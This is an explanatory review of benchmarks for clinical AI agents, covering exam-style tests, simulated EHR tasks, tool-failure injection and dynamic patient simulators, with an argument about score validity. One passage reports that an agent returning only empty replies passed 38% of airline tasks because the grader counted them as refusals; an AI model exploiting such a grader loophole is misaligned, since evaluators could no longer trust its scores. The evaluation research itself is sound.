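# Benchmarks for clinical AI agents: correct execution and clinical judgement under uncertainty

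## What clinical agents do and how they came to be tested

A clinical agent is an AI system that carries out a clinical task in several steps by calling software tools, instead of answering a single question. It may look up a patient's blood results, order a scan, prescribe a drug and write up what it did. A benchmark for clinical agents is a fixed set of such tasks, each with a patient, an instruction and a scoring method, so that researchers can compare systems under the same conditions. Most check whether the agent took the actions that clinicians listed in advance. Doctors also have to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether an action is worth its risk. The main open question about these benchmarks is how much researchers can learn about an agent's ability to make such decisions from its score on a fixed list.

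A clinical agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, distinguish agents from two earlier kinds of medical AI. A conventional machine-learning model turns a fixed input, such as an X-ray, into a prediction. A language model on its own turns a question into a written reply. An agent gathers information, uses tools and adjusts its next step according to the results. Researchers use the word "agent" loosely, so Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, selected systems for their review regardless of whether they were called agents. Each system had to pursue a goal over several steps and have at least one working mechanism such as planning, tool use or memory. They provisionally counted 557 studies of such systems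 between January 2022 and July 2026.

### One task from start to finish

Potassium helps keep the heartbeat regular, and too little or too much in the blood can be dangerous. Suppose a hospital doctor tells an agent to check a patient's potassium, replace it if it is low, order a repeat test for 8 a.m. the next day and leave a note. *MedAgentBench v2*, by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, gives a shorter version of this task, and the example here uses the same dosing rule.

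The agent starts with the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's database of the patient's notes, results, orders and prescriptions. It has to request each part of the record separately through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface for reading and writing health records. FHIR sorts the record into typed entries. A blood result is an Observation, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a request for a test or a referral is a ServiceRequest. A tool call is one request by the agent to read, compute or change something in the record. The first tool call here searches for this patient's Observations with the code for potassium.

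The newest result is several days old, so the agent makes a second call to request a fresh sample. The laboratory reports 3.2. The rule sets the lower limit at 3.5 and the dose at 10 milliequivalents of potassium for every 0.1 below it, so the agent calculates a shortfall of 0.3 and a dose of 30. It creates the prescription with a third call and requests the repeat test with a fourth. Finally, it writes a note with the result, the dose and the plan.

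Some of an agent's calls only read the record, while others change it. In a real hospital, a nurse or pharmacist would act on those changes, but not on a sentence in the note. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark *PhysicianBench* from real consultations between doctors and examined how two leading models failed. When an action went wrong, it was usually because the agent had described the right order in its note but never placed it.

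The harness is the software that runs all this. It gives the model its instruction and tools, carries out each tool call, returns the result and records what happens. It repeats this until the agent gives a final answer or reaches a limit, which Liu and colleagues set at 100 turns. The trajectory is the whole sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one attempt. After the attempt, a grader checks the trajectory against a rubric, which consists of a fixed list of criteria for the task and a rule for turning them into a score. Each criterion is a statement about the trajectory that the grader can mark as met or not met, such as "the agent prescribed 30 milliequivalents of potassium by mouth" or "the agent requested a repeat test for eight the next morning". An agent shows execution correctness when it carries out the actions the rubric requires and none that it forbids.

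### From exam questions to a working record

Before there were agents to test, researchers tested medical AI with exam questions like those given to medical students. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known collection, MedQA, which contains 12,723 English questions from American licensing-exam material, along with larger sets in Chinese. One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain when urinating for three days. It gives his sexual history, his temperature and the results of three urine tests, then lists four possible causes, of which chlamydia is correct. The best program of the time answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

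Scores then rose fast. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) cites a rise on the US medical licensing exam from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, above the 87% scored by human experts. By the time of *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), the standard medical question sets were mostly saturated, meaning the leading models had largely mastered the material and the questions hardly separated them any more.

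Exam questions gave the field a common measure of medical knowledge, with answers that are seldom disputed. But they leave out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already taken the history and chosen the tests. In one question about a young man with painful urination, the patient has already mentioned a night in Cancún, and someone has already ordered a urine culture.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, replaced four-option questions with 5,000 health conversations. The model writes a free reply in each, which is marked using rubrics designed by physicians. This added a way to mark questions that have many acceptable answers. HealthBench came after the first simulated patients, but it resembles the exams in that the model uses no tools and does not access patient records, as Liu and colleagues point out.

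AgentClinic makes the model gather information about the case instead of giving it a finished description. The model under test plays the doctor, a second language model plays the patient and has only the history and symptoms, a third holds the examination findings and test results, and a fourth, the moderator, has the correct diagnosis. The doctor gets 20 exchanges with the patient and the third model before it must give a diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues made some of the cases from MedQA questions, so they could compare the two formats directly. For some models, accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its MedQA level, and MedQA scores only weakly predicted AgentClinic scores. GPT-4 reached 52% accuracy with 20 exchanges but only 25% with 10, probably because it had gathered too little information by then.

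In the journal version of *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) added three physicians who worked under the same limits. They averaged 54%, against 62.1% for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with only three people and a margin of 28.5 points either way, the comparison cannot establish whether the model is better than physicians. AgentClinic's lasting contribution is requiring the model to find the facts itself. However, the test ends at the diagnosis, so it does not involve prescribing anything or changing a record.

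*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) took that step by putting the agent inside a virtual EHR. Clinicians wrote 300 tasks in ten categories, and the agent worked on them through FHIR in a database of 100 realistic patient profiles with more than 700,000 entries. Some tasks only require looking up information. Others require the agent to order a drug, such as potassium, according to a dosing rule, or to order a new test if the last one is too old. Jonathan Chen, the senior author, described the change in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025): "Chatbots say things. AI agents can do things." The best of the 12 models, again a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks, and the weakest completed 4%.

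Most MedAgentBench tasks were short. Liu and colleagues call them predominantly single-step, which slightly overstates the case, since Chen and colleagues list four of the ten categories as needing three or more tool calls. More seriously, the benchmark assessed the order an agent intended without executing it and then inspecting the record, a limitation Liu and colleagues also raise.

Scores soon rose above 70%. In the original set-up, the agent had to compose raw web requests and often made syntax errors unrelated to medicine. Chen and colleagues supplied ready-made FHIR tools and a calculator, rewrote the instructions, and reached 91% with GPT-4.1. They then let the agent keep written lessons from tasks it had failed, and the score rose to 98%.

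One of those lessons came from a category in which the agent must find the latest HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and order a new test if the result is more than a year old. Some patients had no result, and the instruction did not cover them. The agent sometimes ordered the test for these patients and sometimes did not, until it had a stored lesson, taken from the expected answer, that a missing result counts as an old one. New employees have to learn house rules in much the same way, and an agent that can do so is useful. But learning this rule is weak evidence of better medical judgement, because either reading of the instruction was reasonable.

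Later benchmarks set longer tasks. Those in PhysicianBench take 27 tool calls on average, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model that Liu and colleagues tested in the spring of 2026, completed 46% of them in a single attempt. Newer models have since done better, and *HealthAgentBench* (2026) found steady gains from one generation to the next, though models still have much room to improve on its tasks.

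### Acting before the facts are in

In the potassium task, the doctor has already decided when to give potassium (when the level is below 3.5) and how to calculate the dose. Agents can still get this wrong. At first, the agent that Chen and colleagues built ordered potassium whatever the level was, so it could write a well-formed prescription for a patient who did not need it. Reading the instruction more carefully fixes that mistake, but much of medicine comes with no such instruction.

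A patient's symptoms usually fit several diseases, and the doctor keeps all of them in mind, some more likely than others, until something rules them out. Tests help, but they take time, and they can come back normal in a sick patient or abnormal in a healthy one. Treatment can cause harm, especially when the diagnosis is wrong. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because the patient may be getting worse and the right plan can change within hours. Clinical reasoning under uncertainty means choosing what to ask, test and treat under these conditions, and changing course as new information arrives.

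Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues consider a match with one final answer insufficient evidence of skill, because two good doctors may take different routes through the same case. They draw a comparison with video games such as Pokémon, where deciding when to enter a battle is a different skill from executing the move. Tests of medical AI have been slow to cover the first skill. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that many claims of physician-level performance rest on narrow or controlled evaluations without the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care. Fan and colleagues found much the same across their 557 studies, which mostly relied on public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small expert panels, and examined uncertainty and safety less consistently.

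A patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. The cause may be a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Blood thinners keep the clot from growing, and delaying treatment can be fatal. But the cause may also be an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the main artery from the heart. Blood is entering the artery wall through the tear, and a blood thinner can make the bleeding fatal. The quick blood test for clots may not help, because its result can be high in both conditions. A scan can usually tell them apart, but arranging it and moving the patient takes time, and the patient's blood pressure is falling.

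*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026), a benchmark of emergency care, draws on a catalogue of 152 pairs of conditions that present alike but need different treatment, including heart attack and aortic dissection. In tasks involving that pair, a typical criterion is that the agent did not order a blood thinner while dissection was still possible.

Suppose an agent prescribes the blood thinner for the breathless patient straight away. The order itself is correct, with the right drug for a clot, the right dose for the patient's weight and a valid FHIR request. Whether the patient should have received the drug depends on how likely each disease was at that moment, how long the scan would have taken and how much harm each mistake could do. The prescription would look identical in the patient's record if another agent had placed it only after asking whether the pain was tearing through to the back, checking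 for a difference in blood pressure between the arms and judging a dissection unlikely enough.

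## Stating what a score is meant to prove

A criterion that checks only whether the agent prescribed the blood thinner gives the same score to an agent that guessed and one that first judged a dissection unlikely. Whether that is a problem depends on what the developer wants to conclude from the score. If a doctor has already chosen the drug and the agent only has to enter the order, both agents did the job. But if the agent is supposed to decide who gets the drug, the score doesn't measure the most important difference between them.

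Educational testers faced this problem long before AI. They regard a score as valid when evidence supports the conclusion people draw from it. Kane (2013) set out a method for checking this in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The tester writes down the conclusion, lists the steps that lead to it from the score, and looks for evidence for each step. Cook and Hatala (2016) explain the method for medical training in *Validation of educational assessments* and compare its first stage to stating a hypothesis before an experiment. They advise testers to write down as many assumptions as they can and test the most doubtful ones first.

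### Writing the claim

For a clinical agent, the claim has to specify the role, the patients, the actions the agent may take and the supervision it works under. Fan and colleagues also want developers to state which tools the agent has, what happens when it fails and who is responsible.

A claim about the potassium agent might read: "On the general medical wards of one hospital, the agent reads the blood results of adults with healthy kidneys and drafts potassium orders, and a doctor approves each draft before a nurse can act on it." A bolder claim would cover the same wards and patients, but the agent would place the orders itself, up to a fixed dose, and call a doctor only when a result falls outside set limits.

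*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical agents by this kind of difference into three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent makes suggestions and a clinician confirms every decision. At the middle level, it plans and uses tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it. At the highest, it runs the whole workflow and calls a person only for exceptions. The drafting agent belongs at the middle level, and the placing agent comes close to the highest, which no system in the survey had fully reached.

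Suppose two agents run on the same model and each gets the dose wrong in one order out of 50. One places its own orders, and the other drafts them for a doctor to approve. The first agent's errors reach the patient unless a nurse or pharmacist notices. The harm from the second depends on how many wrong drafts the doctor approves. The doctor may catch nearly all of them, or may stop reading closely after a month of good ones. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call for stricter evaluation of agents that carry out workflows than of agents that support clinicians. That is reasonable for the agent's own errors, but a claim about the drafting agent also needs evidence about how well doctors check its drafts, which is largely unnecessary for a claim about the agent that places orders.

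*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes the BenchmarkCard, a form on which designers write down their benchmark's assumptions. One question on it is whether the benchmark treats the model's output as the final decision. A benchmark does this whenever its grader inspects the agent's orders directly. This suits an agent that places orders itself, but for an agent that only drafts them, it leaves out the person who makes the final decision.

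The developer also has to name the ability under test precisely. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, although almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, even by a generous standard that accepted, for example, an author's suggestion that a new design captured users' intentions better.

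In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks measure what they are named for. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked them differently. One well-known test of social bias produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. All 56 benchmarks use a single question and reply, so the result may not carry over to agents, but "safe" is at least as loose a word in medicine. "The agent does not order a drug to which the record lists an allergy" is a narrower claim than "the agent is safe" and much easier to test.

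### From the score to the decision

In Kane's method, four inferences connect a score with a decision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning and writes the general form as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only together with a set of assumptions A. The paper compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, since one failed inference can leave the conclusion unsupported.

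The scoring inference is that the grader marked each attempt correctly and that the criteria captured what matters in the task. To support it, a developer can show how clinicians wrote the criteria, how often trained graders agree, and how the grader marks attempts known to be good or bad. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty replies on a set of airline customer-service tasks. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because some requests were impossible to fulfil and the grader accepted an empty reply as a correct refusal. A clinical benchmark has the same weakness if an agent can pass by leaving the patient's record unchanged.

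The choice of criteria can change the conclusion even when the grader makes no mistakes. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), 31 models questioned virtual patients, requested examinations and recorded a diagnosis. The best models' diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%, but they succeeded on fewer than 30% of the tasks when the criteria also covered the rest of the same encounters.

An evaluator generalises by using a model's performance on a benchmark's tasks to infer how it would perform on other tasks of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for this inference: the model is independent of the test material, the tasks are a random sample of their kind, and there are enough of them. Developers of medical benchmarks often don't check the first condition. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a tutorial on healthcare benchmarks, cites a review of 53 medical benchmarks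 in which 92% did not address whether the test material had been in a model's training data. Benchmarks can also leave out important kinds of cases. Dent drew HealthCraft's 195 tasks from a catalogue of 370 conditions and lists most obstetric emergencies among the gaps. A high HealthCraft score is therefore little evidence of how a model would perform in the care of women in labour, and a claim that includes them needs more obstetric tasks.

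The next step, the extrapolation inference, is that performance in the simulation carries over to the ward. The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model on the benchmark and on real cases. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) matched each MedQA exam question they used with ten hospital notes in which doctors had settled on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 was right on 71% of the exam questions but only 28% of the real cases. On cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, it was right 29% of the time, so a correct exam answer barely helped predict whether it would be right about a real patient.

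Those models are now old. The experiment also probably exaggerates the gap, because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes and two cases with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. The design is still useful because a hospital can repeat the experiment with current models and publish the result without releasing any records.

More recent models show a gap too. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) introduces *Med Evidence Bench*, which scores answers from 0 to 1 according to how well they follow traceable medical evidence. Ten models scored at least 0.975 on knowledge of guidelines but between 0.182 and 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios, all in Chinese. In those scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for picking out the clinical facts and 0.160 for turning them into recommendations. The models' ranking also changed from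 one level of the benchmark to another, so a hospital could not safely pick a model by its guideline score.

Some of the loss in practice comes from the people using the system. Raman and colleagues reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public consulted language models about medical problems. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when they worked alone from complete cases written by doctors. This fell to 83% with questions written by patients and to 64% with a conversation. In the trial, where people used the models and made their own decisions, it was 34%. Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points lost to conditions that a better benchmark could reproduce. The remaining 30, which they obtained by subtraction, depend on what people do with the advice, so better test cases would not reveal them. The split may be different for doctors reviewing an agent's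 drafts, but the drafting claim needs a similar experiment.

Even if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent would perform in practice, the hospital would still have to decide whether that was good enough. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Its results are reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and to the treatment of cancers that were better left untreated. The decision inference therefore needs evidence about consequences, including harm to particular groups of patients and effects on the rest of the hospital.

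The same score can also justify one decision and not another. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* examines a yes-or-no checklist for assessing staff who prepare a surgical robot, and finds enough evidence to use it for feedback in training but not for accreditation. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an exam where the evidence justifies using it to pass medical students in paediatrics but not to license doctors for independent practice. A hospital could likewise decide that a score justifies letting an agent draft orders but not place them.

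Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that even when each step of an argument has good evidence, separate studies may not support the conclusion when combined, because the system, the patients or the outcome changes between them. Suppose a benchmark shows that an agent gets 2% of potassium doses wrong, and a hospital study shows that pharmacists catch nine dosing errors out of ten. We can't combine these figures to conclude that 0.2% of orders will reach patients with an error, because the pharmacists were checking doctors' orders, and the agent may make mistakes that they are not used to looking for. Someone would have to measure how many of the agent's own errors pharmacists catch.

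### "Necessary but not sufficient"

Dent is unusually explicit about what HealthCraft's results can show. The benchmark measures correct execution under a fixed rubric, in a simulated record that always responds the same way. It does not measure clinical reasoning under uncertainty, calibrated judgement of risk or behaviour in a working hospital. Dent concludes that a strong result is "necessary but not sufficient evidence of clinical readiness".

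The second half of that statement is right. An agent could meet every criterion without facing a case where the right action depends on weighing one danger against another, and such cases are common in an emergency department.

The first half, that an agent must achieve a strong result to be ready for clinical work, is false for roles that do not need the tools. An agent that reads a scan report and suggests diagnoses to a doctor may do this very well without being able to place an order. Even an agent that places orders may not need everything in HealthCraft, which includes tasks on EMTALA, the American law that requires hospitals to assess and stabilise emergency patients. A British hospital would have no reason to reject an agent for failing those tasks.

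A ready agent can also fail because the test is faulty. In early versions of HealthCraft, the grading software dropped part of what the agent had written in its tool calls, so no agent could meet some of the safety-critical criteria. Dent repaired this and five other faults together, and GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 4.6% to 12.6%. The effect of each repair is unknown. The faults had also helped agents on some criteria. When Dent re-marked old attempts with the repaired grader, 602 verdicts changed from met to not met and nine changed the other way.

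A rubric can be too strict even when the software works correctly. Good doctors may handle the same case differently, so an agent can lose marks for a safe course of action that the rubric leaves out. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks define an acceptable range of practice instead of one fixed answer.

A narrower version of Dent's statement is sound. An agent that places orders must be able to place them correctly, and a low score on well-made tasks from its own role is strong evidence that it cannot. Raman and colleagues also call benchmarks necessary but not sufficient, but they mean that an evaluation should include them. This claim is easier to defend because a hospital can require every candidate to take a test without believing that every ready candidate will pass.

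### How much a pass changes

If "necessary" and "sufficient" are matters of degree, we can use probabilities to work out how much of the statement still holds. In an invented example, a hospital is considering 1,000 agents for one role, and 20% of them are ready for it. Of the ready agents, 90% pass a benchmark, compared with 30% of the unready ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 180 | 20 | 200 |
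| Unready | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Of the 420 agents that pass, 180 are ready, so a pass raises the chance that an agent is ready from 20% to about 43%. More than half of the agents that pass are still unready. Of the 580 that fail, 20 are ready, or about 3%. A fail is therefore nearly decisive, although the hospital would turn away 20 agents that could have done the job. These chances also depend on the share of candidates that are ready to begin with. If that share were only 5%, a pass would raise the chance from 5% to just 14%.

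Passing would be necessary for readiness if all 200 ready agents passed, and sufficient if none of the 800 unready ones did. If every ready agent passed, the chance that a passing agent is ready would rise only from 43% to 45%. Cutting the pass rate of unready agents from 30% to 10% would instead raise it to 69%. Developers who want a pass to be stronger evidence of readiness should therefore look for tasks that unready agents fail, such as those in which a correctly formed order is wrong for the patient.

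If a second benchmark with the original pass rates were added, an agent that passed both would also have a 69% chance of being ready. This holds only if, within the ready group and within the unready group, passing one test makes an agent no more likely to pass the other. That condition may not hold, because Desai and colleagues found that, in some cases, benchmarks with the same scoring format produced more similar model rankings than did benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. An unready agent that passed one checklist through tidy execution would probably pass the next in the same way.

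## Building the record, the tools and the patient

A task can separate ready agents from unready ones only if their mistakes have visible effects in the simulated hospital. If the patient never gets worse, an agent can wait an hour too long for a scan without consequence. A simulation in which every order goes through also can't test whether the agent would notice a failed one. Developers therefore decide much of what a benchmark can detect when they build its records, tools and patients, before anyone writes the scoring criteria.

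Dent's HealthCraft and Liu and colleagues' PhysicianBench differ on most of these choices, but in both, the patient's condition stays the same throughout the task.

### Where the records come from

A program generated HealthCraft's emergency department, which has 3,987 entries of 14 types, including patients, visits, beds, staff, insurance details and treatment protocols. The program makes its random choices from a fixed seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence, so every attempt begins in an identical hospital. Because the patients are invented, Dent could publish all of them and build exactly the case a task needs, such as a dissection that looks like a heart attack. But an invented record contains only the complications its designer thought of.

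PhysicianBench is based on real written consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. Liu and colleagues took de-identified records from Stanford, shifted the dates, changed demographic details and adjusted some clinical values without changing their medical meaning. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks. Because the records come from real patients, they include overlapping illnesses and untidy histories that are hard to invent.

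A real patient record covers only what happened. If an agent orders a scan that the patient's doctors never ordered, there is no result to give it. The sandbox for a system called MIRA returns "N/A" in such cases. The record of a patient who received a drug also can't show what would have happened without it. A developer who wants the patient to respond to the agent's choices has to invent the responses.

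### What the agent can see and do

HealthCraft has 24 tools. Twelve search or read the record, four calculate or check something, six change the record, and two carry out a complete discharge or transfer. One of the calculating tools applies published decision rules, such as the Wells score for a suspected clot. The agent has to pick the right rule and supply the right findings, but it doesn't have to remember the formula. PhysicianBench has 14 tools, nearly all of which read or create one type of FHIR entry, so its agents have to work out risk scores themselves. The tools a benchmark provides can therefore affect which skills it tests.

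In PhysicianBench, the instruction gives the agent's role, the patient, the date and the task, and the agent has to search for the rest. Models made an average of 27 tool calls per task, but GPT-5.5 made about 42 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 16. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 made many more calls than the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, on the tasks where GPT-5.5 did better. They suggest that the deeper search kept its answers closer to the facts. Opus 4.6, for example, described one patient as not taking a type of stomach-acid drug, even though one was in the record.

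HealthCraft deliberately makes the search harder. Its search tools return at most ten results and don't indicate whether there are more, so an agent has to consider that some may be missing. Some laboratory results arrive two hours late, and some vital signs are not yet in the record. Triage and nursing notes may give different times. Other records contain unclear abbreviations or abnormal findings unrelated to the illness. The seed also fixes this noise, so it is the same for every model.

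### When the patient never changes

Both benchmarks carry out the agent's orders, which MedAgentBench originally did not. PhysicianBench runs each attempt in its own container, a sealed copy of a working FHIR server with the patient's record already loaded, and discards it afterwards. Liu and colleagues write each step as

s₍t+1₎ = T(s₍t₎, a₍t₎)

where s₍t₎ is the content of the record at step t, a₍t₎ is the agent's tool call, and T is a fixed rule. If the agent prescribes a drug, the next state contains the prescription. If it only reads, the next state is the same as the last. Nothing else can alter the state, so the patient is exactly as ill after 100 calls as after one.

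In one PhysicianBench task, a patient whose body makes too little cortisol reports worsening fatigue and unstable blood pressure despite taking replacement hormone. The agent has to decide whether the dose is too low, propose a new one and write down what to do if the symptoms don't improve. The task has no follow-up visit, so the benchmark can check that the agent wrote a backup plan, but not whether it would recognise when to use it.

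The loss is greater in an emergency, as with the earlier patient who has either a clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta. If the patient cannot deteriorate, waiting does no harm, so the best policy is always to withhold the blood thinner, order the scan and keep reading. A criterion that forbids the blood thinner while a tear is still possible rewards this policy every time, even though a real patient might die of the clot during the wait. Dent calls the static patient the largest gap between HealthCraft and real emergency care.

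### When a tool fails

HealthCraft's tools also respond immediately and never time out, so Dent treats its scores as an upper bound. Hospital software can be slow or time out. Suppose the potassium agent prescribes 30 milliequivalents and gets a message that the server has timed out. The message doesn't show whether the server saved the prescription before the connection dropped. If the agent resends the order, the prescribed total could double to 60, and if it moves on, the patient could get no potassium. The agent therefore has to search the record for its order before deciding whether to resend it.

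Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, added failures like this one to tasks from MedAgentBench. A tool could time out, fail temporarily, reject a search term it used to accept, or return old results, another patient's results or an unconfirmed result that conflicts with the final one. The main experiment tested eight small open models, one of them in two modes, on 806 combinations of 255 tasks and suitable faults. With a fault added, each model failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of its attempts at tasks it had solved when the tools worked.

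Retrying made some errors worse. In 60 attempts, the server saved the order and then reported a timeout. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, created 51 duplicate orders when the harness retried automatically and five when it did not.

Zhan and colleagues then put a software layer called MedGuard between the agent and its tools. It checks that results belong to the right patient and looks for an existing order before repeating one. No model created a duplicate in those 60 attempts with MedGuard, and success on the tasks each model could otherwise solve rose by 14 to 47 percentage points. With MedGuard, some models completed more tasks but also made more forbidden changes to the record. Llama 3.1 8B made such changes in 125 of 202 attempts without MedGuard and in 174 with it. MedGuard also relies on saved orders being searchable immediately. When the order stayed hidden from the next search,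 all four models in that test failed all 60 attempts.

In another set of tasks, MedGuard stopped Qwen3.5-9B from making any forbidden changes, but successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. Judging by the logs, MedGuard appears to have replaced detailed error messages with a vague one, after which the agent repeated the same bad request and never placed the order. Developers therefore have to report unfinished tasks as well as unsafe ones.

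These failure rates do not predict how often agents would fail in a hospital. The largest model in the study had about 20 billion parameters, and leading models may recover better. Zhan and colleagues also chose how often each fault occurred without estimating how common it is in practice. Still, the experiment reveals errors that a benchmark with perfect tools cannot. In HealthCraft, repeating an order can silently create a duplicate, but Dent designed the tasks to avoid this situation.

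### Patients who get worse

Many benchmarks reveal a case gradually while the patient's condition stays the same. In *CP-Env* (2025), test results appear only after the agent orders the tests. *ClinEnv* (2026) divides a case into stages, and at each one the agent has to question a simulated patient, nurse, laboratory and history-keeper before it makes a decision. These designs test whether an agent asks for the right information but not whether it asks in time, which would require the illness to progress while the agent works.

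*A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simulated hospital with two linked parts, one for the patients' illnesses and one for beds, staff and equipment. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version, in which the agent is the only doctor on a six-hour emergency shift with 12 patients, four beds and six nurses. Each turn lasts five simulated minutes. A history and examination together take ten minutes, an MRI scan 40 minutes, and laboratory tests between 15 minutes and about two hours.

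Some patients are in no danger. Each of the others has a hidden time limit, which is 30 to 60 minutes for the most severe cases and 90 to 120 minutes for moderate ones. If the agent has not completed the required treatment by then, the patient's vital signs start to worsen. A severe patient may collapse, which occupies the doctor for 20 to 30 minutes while everyone else waits.

Yuan and colleagues tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten such shifts. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.39 for diagnosis but only 2.94 for carrying out the critical actions and 3.34 for doing so in time. One patient had atrial flutter, a fast and abnormal heart rhythm. The agent recognised it and gave a blood thinner and fluids, but nothing to slow the heart. The patient's heart rate then rose from 135 to 153 and the oxygen level fell from 95% to 86%. The agent still did not add the missing drug, despite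 these warning signs, which a static patient would not have shown.

As the long shift went on, the agent also became more likely to discharge, admit or transfer patients after ordering at most one treatment. It did so with 16% of patients in the first two hours and 57% in the last two. For a modified agent with separate helpers and a better manual, the share rose only from 10% to 12% on the same patients, so differences between earlier and later patients cannot fully explain the first agent's increase. A benchmark that gives the agent one patient at a time would not reveal this problem.

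A simulated patient stops getting worse when the agent completes a fixed list of critical actions, though, so a sensible alternative that is not on the list might not help. The effect of other treatments depends on GPT-4.1, the language model that writes each patient's vital signs, examination findings and test results. The developers also check automatically for implausible output, and a physician who reviewed 2,802 items agreed with the check's results 92.5% of the time. This agreement supports the check, but it does not establish that simulated patients respond to the wrong drug as real ones would. The simulator is therefore better evidence of whether an agent takes all the required actions on time than of whether it weighs risks well.

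*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) uses BodyInteract, a commercial simulator for training clinicians. The clock keeps running while the model reasons, and a patient with pneumonia who waits too long may develop dangerously low oxygen and stop producing urine. Liu and colleagues describe the hidden part of the state in PhysicianBench as the record, which an agent can uncover by searching, whereas Meincke and colleagues describe it as the patient's true condition, which nobody observes directly. The agent must form a belief, meaning a probability for each possible condition, from symptoms and test results alone, and decide when another test is worth the delay.

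Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 95.0% of its runs on three emergency cases, compared with 89.3% for medical students, but the time limit affected them differently because the harness pressed the buttons for the model, while people had to find their way through the menus. Each case also compressed hours of care into 20 minutes. The study's emergency physician ran out of time on one, which Meincke and colleagues attribute mainly to the unfamiliar software. A developer who adds time pressure has to make sure that the benchmark measures medical decisions and not skill with the interface.

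Other researchers train a model on hospital records to predict how a patient will change after treatment. *EHRWorld* (2026) does this for hospital stays from admission to discharge. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) does it for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and gives three general language models access to the predictions in 725 test episodes. Even with this access, the models could misinterpret the predictions and choose treatments that improved the next few readings but led to a worse outcome later. A grader that scores only the next set of vital signs would reward the same mistake. Patient simulations learned from records may also mislead because doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest people, so a model can mistake the treatment for the cause of a death.

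### Six bugs in HealthCraft

Even a simple environment can have faults that change the results. Dent circulated scores from an earlier version of HealthCraft before six faults were found.

| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The grader ignored some details in the agents' tool calls | Agents could not meet some criteria and met others too easily |
| The tool descriptions given to agents differed from the server's | The server rejected calls that should have worked |
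| Some records lacked links to test requests | Some criteria depended on missing data |
| Some instructions contained the same policy text twice | The repetition crowded out clinical information |
| If the full medical catalogue was unavailable, the software loaded five conditions instead of 370 | Agents had little to look up, and no warning appeared |
| The transfer tool marked a transfer complete too early | The log did not yet show the receiving hospital's part |

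After the repairs, the mean reward (the average score per attempt, from 0 to 1) fell from 0.730 to 0.634 for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 0.264 to 0.546 for GPT-5.4. Claude's lead shrank from 0.466 to 0.088. Claude still scored higher, although Dent describes the result as a change in which model looks stronger.

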